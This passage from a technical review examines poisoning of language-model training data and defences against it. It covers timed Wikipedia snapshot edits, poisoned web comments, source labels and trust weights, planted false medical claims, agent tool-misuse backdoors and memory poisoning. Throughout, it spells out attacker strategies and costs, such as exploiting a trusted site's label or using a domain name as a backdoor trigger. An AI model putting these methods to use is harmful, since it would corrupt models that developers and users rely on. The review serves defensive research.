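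The estimate is for an English corpus. Graf and colleagues suggest that attackers could more easily supply a large share of the available text in languages with few web pages, so developers of models for those languages may face a greater risk.

### Wikipedia's snapshots

Wikipedia volunteers check edits and often undo vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so developers normally download a snapshot, which is a copy of all the articles. The Wikimedia Foundation publishes these snapshots on a regular schedule. If a snapshot captures a malicious edit, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it on the live site minutes later.

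Carlini and colleagues, who also bought the expired domains, use the term "frontrunning poisoning" for an attack that exploits this timing. They studied it without editing Wikipedia. At the time, the Foundation captured English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each capture took nearly a day and followed a regular order. The team could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. To allow for uncertainty in their measurements, they assumed that an attacker could predict the time to within an hour.

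To estimate how long a malicious edit would last, they examined all edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by words that editors use to describe them. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit just before it, and found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after that edit.

An attacker has to edit an article before the snapshot captures it, but editing too early gives volunteers more time to respond. The team estimated that, with the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would be in the snapshot if someone edited every article once. At that rate, getting 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot would take about 3,800 edits. The estimate doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its bans on abusive users, so an attack on that scale would probably fail. An attacker who cared about only a few articles could try each of them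 several times.

Of the 35 other language editions the team analysed, 22 were more exposed than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to capture, so the timing is easier to predict. Multilingual models also often rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English models do.

### Random order and delayed release

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. The Foundation could capture the articles in random order, so that an attacker could not predict when the process would reach a particular one. A malicious edit would then have to last through the whole process to be sure of inclusion. If volunteers take *d* hours to revert an edit and the process takes *T* hours, the share of articles protected is about

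1 − *d*/*T*

With an average reversion time of 2.5 hours and a 24-hour process, this is about 90%, assuming the attacker does not use other accounts to restore the edit.

The Foundation could also hold each captured article for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make during that time. Of the edits that volunteers eventually revert, they revert about half within five minutes and about 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore reduce the share of malicious edits that remain from about 50% to 10%. The delay would help less for articles that few people watch and for languages with few moderators. Neither defence removes an edit that moderators consider legitimate.

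### What has changed since

Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published their findings. In January 2026, apparently for unrelated reasons, the Wikimedia Foundation ended its mid-month snapshot run and began publishing a new kind of export that it describes as more stable (*Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps*, 2026).

A monthly schedule gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but a poisoned snapshot also remains the latest one for longer.

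The new exports come from an internal table that the Foundation updates daily with the current version of every page, according to *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). These exports may no longer follow the regular order that Carlini and colleagues observed, but the Foundation does not mention random order or a waiting period for corrections in its records of the change. No one seems to have remeasured how predictable the capture times are.

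The older system also still produces one important file, which contains the articles without most discussion pages. Developers who use this file may be as exposed as they were in 2022.

The Wikimedia Foundation now publishes SHA-256 hashes with the new exports, as *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes, but a file that contains a malicious edit still matches its hash.

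Developers can now also avoid the public schedule. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Foundation's commercial service, offers bulk downloads at times the customer chooses and a live stream of every change. A developer could take a copy at an unannounced time, wait a week, and use the stream to apply the reversions made during that week.

### Edits that nobody reverts

Timing defences do not affect edits that comply with Wikipedia's rules and stay in place. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied 125 such edits that the Pro-Animal Wikipedians made to 115 articles. This volunteer group adds sourced information about animal welfare to articles on subjects such as supermarkets, restaurant chains and politicians. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the paper discloses the researchers' links to animal welfare organisations.

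The team used software that estimates which training texts most influence a model's predictions. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model further on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages, and repeated this with the texts in five different orders. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages always came from the edits. For other questions about the same companies and people, four to six of the top ten came from the edits, which is about what you would expect by chance.

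They also trained one model only on the edits and another only on the random passages. The model trained on the edits predicted animal welfare text better, with a perplexity of 8.4, compared with 12.4 for the other model and 11.9 for the original.

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle a topic, but their experiments support a weaker conclusion. The random passages were not about animal welfare, so any text on the subject might have had the same effect as the edits. The edits also made up half of the additional training data in the main test, but would be a minute fraction of a real corpus. The team argues that current commercial models have already absorbed the edits, but did not test this or measure chatbots' answers to users.

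Even so, edits that last will appear in every later snapshot, and developers often repeat Wikipedia text in training data because they consider it reliable. According to Brazilek and colleagues, The Pile, an early open corpus, gave Wikipedia about three times its natural weight. The volunteers' edits were factual and openly sourced, but someone with a hidden purpose could also make accurate, well-sourced edits that favour one side or contain an unusual phrase. A developer could not easily tell the two kinds of edit apart, and removing all edits by people with strong views would remove much of Wikipedia.

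### Separating comments from the main text

Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software could remove comments or apply stricter filters to them. Because the probabilities multiply, software that removed 90% of the poisoned comments would raise the number of pages an attacker has to try from 190,000 to 1.9 million.

Resiliparse can already recognise at least some comment sections, since its documentation lists an option to treat them as main content. Most of its options are off by default, but Graf and colleagues do not state which setting they used for this one. If they left it off, their 71.9% survival rate would mean that Resiliparse misses most comment sections, and changing the setting would not solve the problem.

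Developers may not realize they can choose whether to keep comments. Trafilatura's basic command includes comments in its output. NVIDIA's toolkit for preparing training data can run Resiliparse, but the toolkit's reference page *stages.text.download.html_extractors.resiliparse* lists only three settings, none of them for comments.

Removing all third-party text would discard the main content of forums and question-and-answer sites, which is their visitors' posts. Extractors already handle these pages poorly. On a scale from 0 to 1, *AICC* (2025) gives Resiliparse 0.53 and Trafilatura 0.58 for matching the correct text of such pages, compared with 0.77 for MinerU-HTML, a newer extractor based on a language model.

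A developer could instead keep the comments and tag where they begin and end. The site's own text could then keep the site's trust weight, while the comments got a lower one. If the developer later discovered a campaign of poisoned comments, they could remove those comments without discarding the articles. The developer has to add the tags before extraction discards the page's markup, and the tags wouldn't help with third-party text inside the main content, such as a wiki edit or a guest article.

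### Less weight for pages open to anonymous posting

Graf and colleagues also propose flagging pages that accept comments without an account, or giving them less weight in training. About 23% of comment pages allow this. If the same share holds in the main sample, that is less than 1% of all crawled pages, which a developer could do without.

The rule would be less effective than it sounds, because the other 77% of comment pages would keep their full weight and an attacker could register to comment on many of them. It would also penalise small blogs for a setting their owners may never have changed, even where every comment is honest. If applied to wikis, it would lower the weight of Wikipedia, which most developers want to raise.

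Site owners can do more than developers here, since they can require accounts, limit how often someone posts, and review comments before publishing them. WordPress runs a large share of websites, so changing its default settings could protect many sites at once, although owners of older sites might not adopt the new settings.

### Comparing captures over time

Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly, so a developer could compare captures and flag pages with new comments. A burst of comments under a ten-year-old recipe would stand out, but most new comments are honest, and a recent news story may attract hundreds in a day. Comparing captures across sites would be more useful. If the same unusual claim appeared under old articles on many unrelated sites between two crawls, one person or group might be responsible. An attacker who varied the wording would be harder to detect.

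The method also needs an earlier capture, which many pages lack. Extraction can introduce differences of its own, so a developer would have to compare the comment sections in the original HTML.

Wikipedia is a much easier case because it keeps every version of an article with the exact time of each edit. A developer could use the most recent version of each article that had stood unchanged for a week. This would exclude most vandalism that editors revert quickly, without any change to the Wikimedia Foundation's snapshot schedule, but a frequently edited article might not have a recent version that qualifies. For those articles, the developer could compare versions and keep the passages that had lasted a week.

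## Telling the model the source through URLs and reliability labels

Instead of filtering out a doubtful page, a developer could keep it and attach a source label, which is a URL, domain name or tag that shows where the document came from. The model would then have to learn from the training data how much to rely on each source. This would keep the small blogs and new sites that a filter removes, and nobody would need to choose a numeric trust weight for each one. But labels protect against poisoning only if the model learns less from a page when its label indicates an unreliable source.

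### Random tags for reliable and unreliable sources

The idea goes back to *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024), first released in 2023. The paper tested whether a model can learn that one source is more reliable than another, and whether the model then learns more from the more reliable one.

The team gave 4,000 famous people random aliases and wrote definitions that linked each alias to a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here xyz is the alias and qwerty is a tag that stands for the source. There were two such tags, both random strings, so the model could not know beforehand what they meant. The team then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia in two stages:

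1. The model learned from definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers. If xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never fitted.
2. The model learned from definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions. The team then asked it about the new aliases.

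In the final test, the correct answers matched the definitions under both tags, so a model that ignored the tags would have done equally well on both. The trained model did better on definitions with the reliable tag. The team calls this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second, although nothing in the second stage rewarded the change. They describe the differences as small but significant. The main results are averages over 20 runs.

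Among the Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. On a harder set of questions about books and films, only the largest of the GPT-Neo models showed it.

One possible explanation involves gradients, which give the direction in which a training example moves the model's parameters. The team compared the gradient of each definition with the gradients of the questions about the same alias:

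alignment = average of cos(*g*(definition), *g*(question))

The cosine between two gradients is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. After the first stage, alignment was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag, so learning one of these definitions would also move the model towards the right answers. The team does not consider this a complete explanation. A second measure, the squared distance between the gradients, showed no such advantage.

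Tagging text as unreliable also did not stop the model from learning it. During training, the model predicted the words of both kinds of definition about equally well, and the difference appeared only when it had to use the definitions to answer questions. Such a tag might therefore help against poisoning with false claims, which do harm when a model uses them elsewhere. But a backdoor that produces gibberish after a trigger may require only that the model learn to continue the text, which the tag did not prevent.

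### When the tag outweighs the evidence

In the main experiment, the tags were always right. The team also varied α, the share of aliases for which each tag was right. At α = 0.5, the tags carried no information, and the model ignored them. The gap between the two tags grew as α rose.

When the tags were right 95% of the time (α = 0.95), false definitions tagged as reliable influenced the model more than true definitions tagged as unreliable, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. A model could therefore also rely on the 5% of claims that a usually reliable source gets wrong.

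In the second stage, the team also gave some definitions a third tag that the model had not seen before. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag, and the team is unsure why.

A newly registered domain would also give the model a label it has not seen. If the result carried over to web text, the model might learn more from an attacker's new site than from an established newspaper. But the order reversed when the team trained on all the data in a single stage. Developers normally shuffle documents from old and new sites together, which is closer to single-stage training, so the risk may be greatest when they train an existing model further on a recent crawl.

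### Web addresses as labels

Web pages already come with a possible source label, their address. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, January 2025) introduced metadata conditioning then cooldown, or MeCo, which places the domain or host name (such as en.wikipedia.org) before each document. The model is trained to predict the document given the name, but not to predict the name itself.

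For the last 10% of training, the team removed the names so that the model would also work on ordinary prompts. Without this step, a 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3% on ten tasks when the prompts contained no names, compared with 55.7% for a model trained normally. With it, the average rose to 56.7%, matching a normal model trained on 50% more text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Normal training (%) | MeCo (%) | Gain in points |
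|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 | 0.2 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 | 0.6 |

The larger models gained more than the smallest, but the gain did not grow steadily with size. The team trained each model once. To estimate random variation, they repeated the last 10% of one normal run with different data, and the average varied by 0.1 points. Those runs shared their first 90%, so the variation between separate runs is probably larger, and the smallest model's gain could be noise.

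One test replaced each name with a random string, such as 7dsjuj3a-olp0, and the average was again 56.7%. Marking which documents came from the same source was therefore enough, even without a recognisable name such as Wikipedia. Topic labels written by another language model did almost as well, at 56.6%.

### Which labels help

Two follow-up studies from the Swiss university EPFL tried other labels on models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The first, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025), found that only full URLs sped up training, while coarse quality scores and broad topic labels did not.

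Even the benefit of URLs depended on the prompt. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with URLs averaged 47.8% on nine tasks, compared with 46.7% for normal training. Without examples, the averages were 46.9% and 46.7%. The team also tried MeCo itself and found no gain, and they suggest that differences in data, models or evaluation software could be the reason.

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that labels other than URLs also work if they are detailed enough. A quality score from 25 to 50 helped, but the same score rounded to 3, 4 or 5 did not. The study also tested the parts of a URL separately.

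| Label before each document | Average over nine tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full URL | 47.7 |
| Domain or host name only | 47.2 |
| The part of the URL after the name | 46.9 |
| "https://" only | 46.6 |
| Detailed quality score | 47.3 |
| Rounded quality score | 46.6 |
| Detailed topic and format | 47.3 |
| Broad topic and format | 46.7 |
| The same five new tokens every time | 47.1 |

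A URL's domain name often indicates the page's format and quality, while the rest of the URL often summarises its subject, as when a news URL repeats the headline.

The last row is a reason to interpret these gains cautiously. Those five tokens were identical for every document, so they contained nothing about its source, yet they raised the average by 0.4 points, compared with 0.5 for the domain name. The model's attention to the tokens differed between good and poor documents, so it had apparently picked up signs of quality from the text alone.

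Combining labels also worked no better than using one. In the first study, a URL with a rounded quality score gave 46.1%, less than with no label. In the second, a URL with a detailed score sped up early training, but the advantage disappeared by the end. A developer who shows the model both a page's URL and a reliability rating might lose the benefit of both.

### Grouping by source is not the same as trust

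Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. The model may learn to favour documents from useful sources, or it may organise what it learns by source without learning which sources are good. Only the first would help against poisoning.

The random strings show that a label needs no prior meaning, but they do not settle the question. The tags in the alias experiment were random too, and the model still learned which one to rely on. A model could learn in the same way to rely on a string that always accompanies Wikipedia articles.

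Putting labels in the prompt also affects a model's answers. Gao and colleagues asked their model commonsense questions without worked examples, and it got 54.7% right. It got 60.9% with the address of the trivia site Fact Monster before each question, and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Starting from Wikipedia's address also made the model's text less toxic.

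This shows that the model associates an address with the kind of text found there, but not whether it treats that text as true when the prompt contains no address. Most users ask questions without naming a source. To test this, a researcher could place conflicting claims under two addresses during training, then ask about them with no address in the prompt. None of the three URL studies did this. They measured general ability on standard tasks, which could improve even if the model gave every source equal weight.

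### Documents that warn of their own falsehood

A more direct approach is to state a document's reliability in plain words. Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried this in *Believe It or Not* (October 2025), a study of implanting false facts in models. They count a model as believing a claim if its answers agree with the claim, and they also test whether the answers hold up under challenge.

For each false fact, they trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated it as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens each, for a total of about 20 million tokens per fact. The false facts ranged from plausible (the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022) to egregious (gravity follows an inverse cube law).

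The team then added warnings to the training text.

| Addition to the training text | Plausible claims | Egregious claims |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence stating that the document is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Little or no effect | Less belief |
| The same sentence with a list of the false statements | Little or no effect | Less belief |
| A warning inside synthetic chats instead of documents | No effect | Less belief |
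| Documents with an instruction to pretend that the claims are true | Less belief on one demanding test | No belief |
| Chats with an instruction to pretend that the claims are true | No belief | No belief |

When the team showed the model a document with a warning and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily recognised that it was false. But after training on the same document, the model still repeated the document's claim. More conspicuous warnings, including one that attributed the document to "Makebelievistan", worked no better.

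Instructions to pretend were far more effective in chats. The team suggests that the model learned to play a role and stopped playing it when they removed the instruction for the test. A developer could not easily use such instructions on a web crawl, because someone would first have to identify the false claims. The instruction was also much less effective in documents, the format closest to web pages.

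The team also varied the apparent source of the claims by having the documents cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. This made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

### Why the experiments disagree

The first stage of the alias experiment trained the model on about 1,000 aliases with the unreliable tag and five questions about each, and the tagged definition was misleading every time. Slocum and colleagues provided no comparable examples. Their model could interpret the warning, but nothing in its training showed that text after such a warning was a poor guide to anything else. It still had to predict the document's words, and the warning did not make the false claim less useful for that.

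One of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' smaller tests supports this explanation. They skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", so the model could rely only on the words' ordinary meaning. The model did better on the "is" statements than on the "is not" statements when asked directly for a name, but not when asked about facts such as the person's country.

Models also make poor use of reliability information given in a prompt rather than during training. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with a hint and the hint's stated accuracy. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, and a hint that is never right rules out its answer. It reports that both models moved substantially towards the hinted answer whether the stated accuracy was 25% or 0%.

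*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. But repeating a claim from a less credible source was enough to reverse the preference. If repetition has a similar effect in training, an attacker could make up for a poor reliability label with more copies.

The two training experiments also measured different things. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared how much a model learned from short definitions under two tags, and even definitions that contradicted the answers had some influence. Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would accept a claim after tens of thousands of documents had repeated it. The two results may be compatible, because a label could slightly reduce each document's effect and still not stop the model from accepting a claim repeated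 that often.

The model's prior knowledge probably matters too. The warnings worked only on egregious claims, which the model already had strong evidence against. An attacker would do better to choose claims the model has little evidence about, such as details about a small company.

Developers therefore can't safely assume that a model will discount doubtful pages because they carry a line such as "low reliability". For the label to work, it would probably have to appear on many pages whose claims other training text confirms or contradicts. Nobody seems to have tested whether a label used this way would hold up against 40,000 documents.

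### How an attacker inherits a good label

If an attacker used the route that Graf and colleagues measured, posting a comment on a newspaper article, the comment would enter the training data under the newspaper's name. Suppose a newspaper has 100,000 pages in the corpus and an attacker gets false comments onto 250 of them. The good label would still be correct for at least 99.75% of the pages. In the alias experiment, a tag that was right only 95% of the time was enough to make false statements more influential than true ones from an unreliable source.

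The most common labels are often sites where members of the public can easily add text. In DCLM, the main corpus that Gao and colleagues used, the five most frequent were Wikipedia, Stack Overflow, the *Guardian*, Urban Dictionary and FanFiction.net. Members of the public write most of the text on all of these except the *Guardian*, so labelling comments separately would not help on the other four.

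An attacker could also earn a good label by publishing accurate articles on subjects that many other pages cover, then add false claims on a subject that nobody else has written about. Nothing in the corpus would contradict those claims. The second stage of the alias experiment was similar, since the model received new definitions with a trusted tag and no questions to check them against.

Alternatively, the attacker could create a network of sites that repeat one another's claims. This might make all their labels look reliable if the claims also outweighed contradictions from the rest of the web. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread material such as conspiracy theories could poison a model by seeming to support a source.

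For most sites, the model would have little evidence either way. In DCLM, the most frequent 2% of site names each have more than about 100 documents and together account for about 65% of the total, while the other 98% share the remaining third. An attacker's site with 250 surviving pages would have more pages in the corpus than nearly all honest sites.

MeCo writes the label as ordinary text at the start of the document, so an attacker could also begin a page with a line that imitates the label of a trusted site. The real label would still come first, and it is unclear whether the imitation would mislead the model. The EPFL studies wrapped their labels in special tokens, which should prevent this attack if the software never converts text from a web page into those tokens.

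### Labels and deliberate poisoning

The URL studies did not add poisoned documents to their training data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues did not use an attacker or a backdoor. Slocum and colleagues came closest to testing poisoned data, because they planted false claims and marked them as false. The marking gave almost no protection when the claims were plausible. But they used warnings instead of source labels, and they fine-tuned a finished model instead of training one from scratch.

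*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (November 2026) warns in its subtitle that reliable metadata "can silently control model behavior", a danger that would remain even if every label were accurate. A model trained with addresses responds to addresses in its prompts, so an attacker might use the name of their own site as a trigger. They would fill the site with text that teaches some behaviour, and the correct label would tie that behaviour to the site's name. An agent that later read a page from the site, with its address in the prompt, might then show that behaviour. The final unlabelled phase would not necessarily remove the association, since Gao and colleagues' model still responded to addresses afterwards.

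A direct test would combine existing experiments. Researchers could train models on labelled web text and add the 250 documents that were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. In different runs, the documents would carry the name of a respected newspaper, a site with a record of false claims, or a site that appears nowhere else in the corpus. After the unlabelled phase, they would try the trigger with no address in the prompt. The labels would have given no protection if the backdoor worked equally well in all three cases, and would have helped an attacker who posts on the newspaper's site if it worked best under the newspaper's name.

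## Weighting training data by source trust

With a trust weight, the developer decides in advance how much the model should learn from each site, instead of leaving the model to infer this from a source label. The weight could come from a human rating, a link-based rank or a list of verified publishers, and developers can apply it in four main ways.

| Method | Effect on 250 poisoned pages on an unrated site | Effect on honest unrated sites |
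|---|---|---|
| Exclude named sources | None, unless the developer has already identified the site | None |
| Keep each low-trust page with probability 0.1 | About 25 pages remain, at full strength | Nine pages in ten disappear |
| Multiply the loss on low-trust pages by 0.1 | All 250 remain, each with about a tenth of its usual effect | All remain, with about a tenth of their usual effect |
| Train only on an approved list | All disappear | All disappear |

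The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. Training on a random tenth of a source's pages changes the model as much, on average, as training on all of them with their loss multiplied by a tenth, but the two methods may not protect it equally well against poisoned pages. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned samples when each batch, the group of texts used for one update, contained many of them. They suspect that a backdoor requires a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text. If so, lowering the loss weight might protect less than sampling, because every poisoned page still contributes to an update. Nobody seems to have compared the two methods.

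Developers already weight their sources, but usually to improve performance. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on each of their larger sources and gave more weight to the sources whose models did well. They aimed to repeat no source more than six times. *Olmo 3* reports that repeating high-quality text consistently worked better than simply filtering by quality. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the multiplier for every source, which helps other researchers rebuild the corpus but also shows an attacker where a planted page would count most.

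An attacker can raise some of these weights directly. *K2-V2* (2025) treats duplication as an indirect sign of quality, giving web documents with 2 to 5 copies a weight of 3 and those with more than 1,000 copies a weight of 10. If a weight of 3 means that the model sees the text three times, an attacker could publish 84 articles twice each and get 252 exposures from 168 pages.

### How many more pages an attacker needs

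The calculation for comments also applies to trust weights. If an attacker needs *n* documents and the developer keeps each low-trust page with probability *w*, about *n*/*w* pages have to get past the other filters. For 250 documents and a weight of 0.1, that is 2,500 pages. Because the selection is random, 2,500 pages would yield at least 250 documents only about half the time, and the attacker would need about 2,760 pages for a 95% chance.

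An attacker who did not account for the weight could easily fail. A weight of 0.4 would leave about 100 of 250 poisoned documents, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Hu and colleagues tested their agent backdoor with the rare-string trigger at different amounts of poison. In single training runs, the agent issued the attacker's command on 20.0% of prompts when poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, but on only 0.8% when it made up 0.01%. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was slightly higher, at 1.4%, which the team attributes to noise.

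An attacker who knows that their pages get a low weight can compensate by publishing more of them, since text is cheap to generate. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 50,000 false medical articles for less than $100, or less than 0.2 cents each.

Domains would probably cost more than the text. Suppose a domain costs $10 a year and a crawler collects 100 pages from it. Each page then costs about 10.2 cents, including the text. The alternative is to place text on a trusted site. If a page costs *a* on the attacker's own site and *b* on a trusted site that the developer repeats *u* times, the trusted site is cheaper when

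*b* < *a* × *u* / *w*

The table uses these assumed prices and six repetitions of the trusted site.

| Weight of the attacker's own sites | Pages needed there | Total cost | Trusted site is cheaper if a page there costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | $26 | $0.61 |
| 0.5 | 500 | $51 | $1.22 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | $255 | $6.12 |
| 0.01 | 25,000 | $2,550 | $61 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | $25,500 | $612 |

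A weight of 0.1 would therefore not deter anyone with a few hundred dollars. A weight of 0.001 might, but at that weight the attacker would save money by paying up to $612 for each page on a trusted site instead. There seems to be no published price for such a page. A sponsored article might cost hundreds of dollars. Wiki edits and comments are usually free, but a comment has only a 0.13% chance of reaching a corpus.

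Honest writers do not publish extra copies of a page to make up for a low weight. At a weight of 0.1, a fact that appears on only one low-trust page has a 90% chance of being left out of the corpus. If three such pages mention it, the chance is still 73%.

### Repeating trusted sources also repeats their poison

If a developer repeats a trusted source six times, the model also trains on any poisoned page in it six times. An attacker who needs 250 exposures then has to place only 42 pages. Kandpal and colleagues trained one model on twice as much text without collecting more, by repeating some sources up to 16 times. At that rate, the attacker would need only 16 pages. On Wikipedia, six repetitions would reduce the estimated number of edits needed for a successful attack from 3,800 to about 650.

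Repeating a poisoned document may be less effective than adding a new one. Kandpal and colleagues warn that extreme repetition can bring diminishing returns for ordinary text, and the same may be true of poisoned text. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments were all different, so the results do not show whether repeated documents are less effective.

Lower weights also reduce the amount of training data. Suppose 90% of a corpus comes from unknown sites and 10% from trusted ones, and the developer gives the unknown sites a weight of 0.1. Only 19% of the original text remains. If the developer makes up the difference by repeating the trusted text, each trusted page appears about nine times, so 27 poisoned pages on trusted sites provide about 250 exposures. If the developer instead repeats all the remaining text about five times, an attacker using unknown sites needs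 475 pages to reach 250 exposures, compared with 2,500 without repetition. The weight gives its full protection only if the developer trains on less text or finds more trustworthy text.

Many developers also finish training with a phase that favours high-quality text. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes one that adds academic and encyclopedic material to selected web pages. Such a phase might weaken a backdoor learned earlier, as further clean training did in Souly and colleagues' study. But poison on a favoured site would be among the last things the model learned. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how poison behaves in this phase.

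### If the required number is not fixed

These calculations assume that 250 documents are enough however large the corpus is. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) used a similar gibberish attack but measured poison as a share of the training data, and found that the attack worked with a share as low as 0.001%. If success depended on that share, an attacker on a 6-trillion-token corpus would need 60 million poisoned tokens, or about 36,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. A weight of 0.1 would raise that to about 360,000 documents, which would be much harder to place.

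The newer evidence favours a fixed number of poisoned examples, although this depends on the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using an attack meant to make an agent misuse its tools. A run counted as successful if the backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, but not its strength after that.

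If pretraining has a similar threshold, a trust weight would stop an attacker whose pages it brought even just below the threshold, but do little against one who published enough pages to exceed it despite the weight. The developer would have to choose the weight without knowing the attacker's aim or the threshold for that aim.

### Medical misinformation in The Pile

False claims planted in training data need no trigger, and they may require more text than a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Alber and colleagues studied such claims using The Pile, a dataset with 22 parts. They classed seven parts as vulnerable because outsiders could add text without rigorous checks: Common Crawl, OpenWebText, GitHub, Stack Exchange, Hacker News, OpenSubtitles and YouTube subtitles. The 15 "stable" parts include PubMed's medical papers and abstracts, court opinions, patents and old books.

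The boundary between stable and vulnerable sources is debatable. Alber and colleagues class Wikipedia as stable because volunteers police it, although they acknowledge that a well-timed edit could enter a snapshot. They also class chat logs from an Ubuntu software channel as stable. PubMed supplied most of the medical terms in The Pile, but Common Crawl, which they class as vulnerable, supplied a significant share, so a developer who removed all seven vulnerable parts would also lose much legitimate medical text.

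The team trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on data that was 0.5% or 1% false articles, and models of 4 billion parameters on data with smaller shares. People then reviewed the models' continuations of prompts about medical topics. The lowest poisoning rate that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001%. The larger models trained on about 105 billion tokens, so an attacker would need about 1 million tokens to reach that rate, or some 1,750 articles of average length. At 0.2 cents each, these would cost about $3.50. If the articles had a trust weight of 0.1, the attacker would need ten times as many, which would cost about $35.

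A developer might not notice the damage, because standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works. Alber and colleagues tried three remedies: prompting for evidence-based answers, adding relevant PubMed abstracts to the prompt, and fine-tuning on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced harmful output. But the models had not learned to follow instructions, so these remedies might work better on a finished chatbot.

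The team's proposed defence checks the model's answers, not its training data:

1. GPT-4 extracts each medical claim as a triplet, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache".
2. Software matches the two medical terms and the relation between them to the closest entries in a database of 416,302 known relations.
3. If the database does not contain the resulting triplet, the software flags the claim as potentially harmful. It reverses the verdict for negative claims such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke".

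The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, but about 20% of the passages it flagged were harmless. It also depends on source trust, because its database comes from PubMed papers and abstracts. A new treatment missing from the database would look like misinformation. The method would be hard to apply to subjects without an agreed body of facts.

### Trust scores in an agent's memory

Alber and colleagues did not test whether a trust weight would have reduced the harm. The closest direct tests of trust weights under attack involve systems that look up text while answering a question. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tests Aegis, a memory system for AI agents that Karunanidhi's company develops. Aegis stores earlier conversations and retrieves 15 entries to help a model answer each question.

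The test used 120 questions about a user's past conversations. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer, such as the wrong number of Spotify playlists. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the memory. A content filter that caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test rejected none of these entries, because nothing in their wording showed that they were false.

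Aegis ranks entries mainly by this score:

*w*ₛ × similarity to the question + *w*ₜ × trust

Entries from the user's own conversations have a trust value of 0.7, and entries from untrusted channels, such as web pages, have a value of 0. An untrusted entry therefore ranks higher only if its advantage in similarity exceeds

0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ

The original settings were *w*ₜ = 0.15 and *w*ₛ = 0.60, so the required advantage was 0.175. The false entries repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. Changing *w*ₜ to 0.35 and *w*ₛ to 0.45 raised the required advantage to 0.544. Karunanidhi then tried two harder cases. One had many honest entries from untrusted channels, and the other had no poison but had the true answers marked as untrusted.

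| Contents of the memory | Trust weight | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No poison | None | 85.0% |
| 360 false entries | None | 30.0% |
| 360 false entries | 0.15 | 31.7% |
| 360 false entries | 0.35 | 47.5% |
| 360 false entries, with 18.7% of the memory honest but untrusted | None | 31.7% |
| The same | 0.35 | 70.0% |
| No poison, true answers marked untrusted | None | 85.8% |
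| The same | 0.35 | 4.2% |

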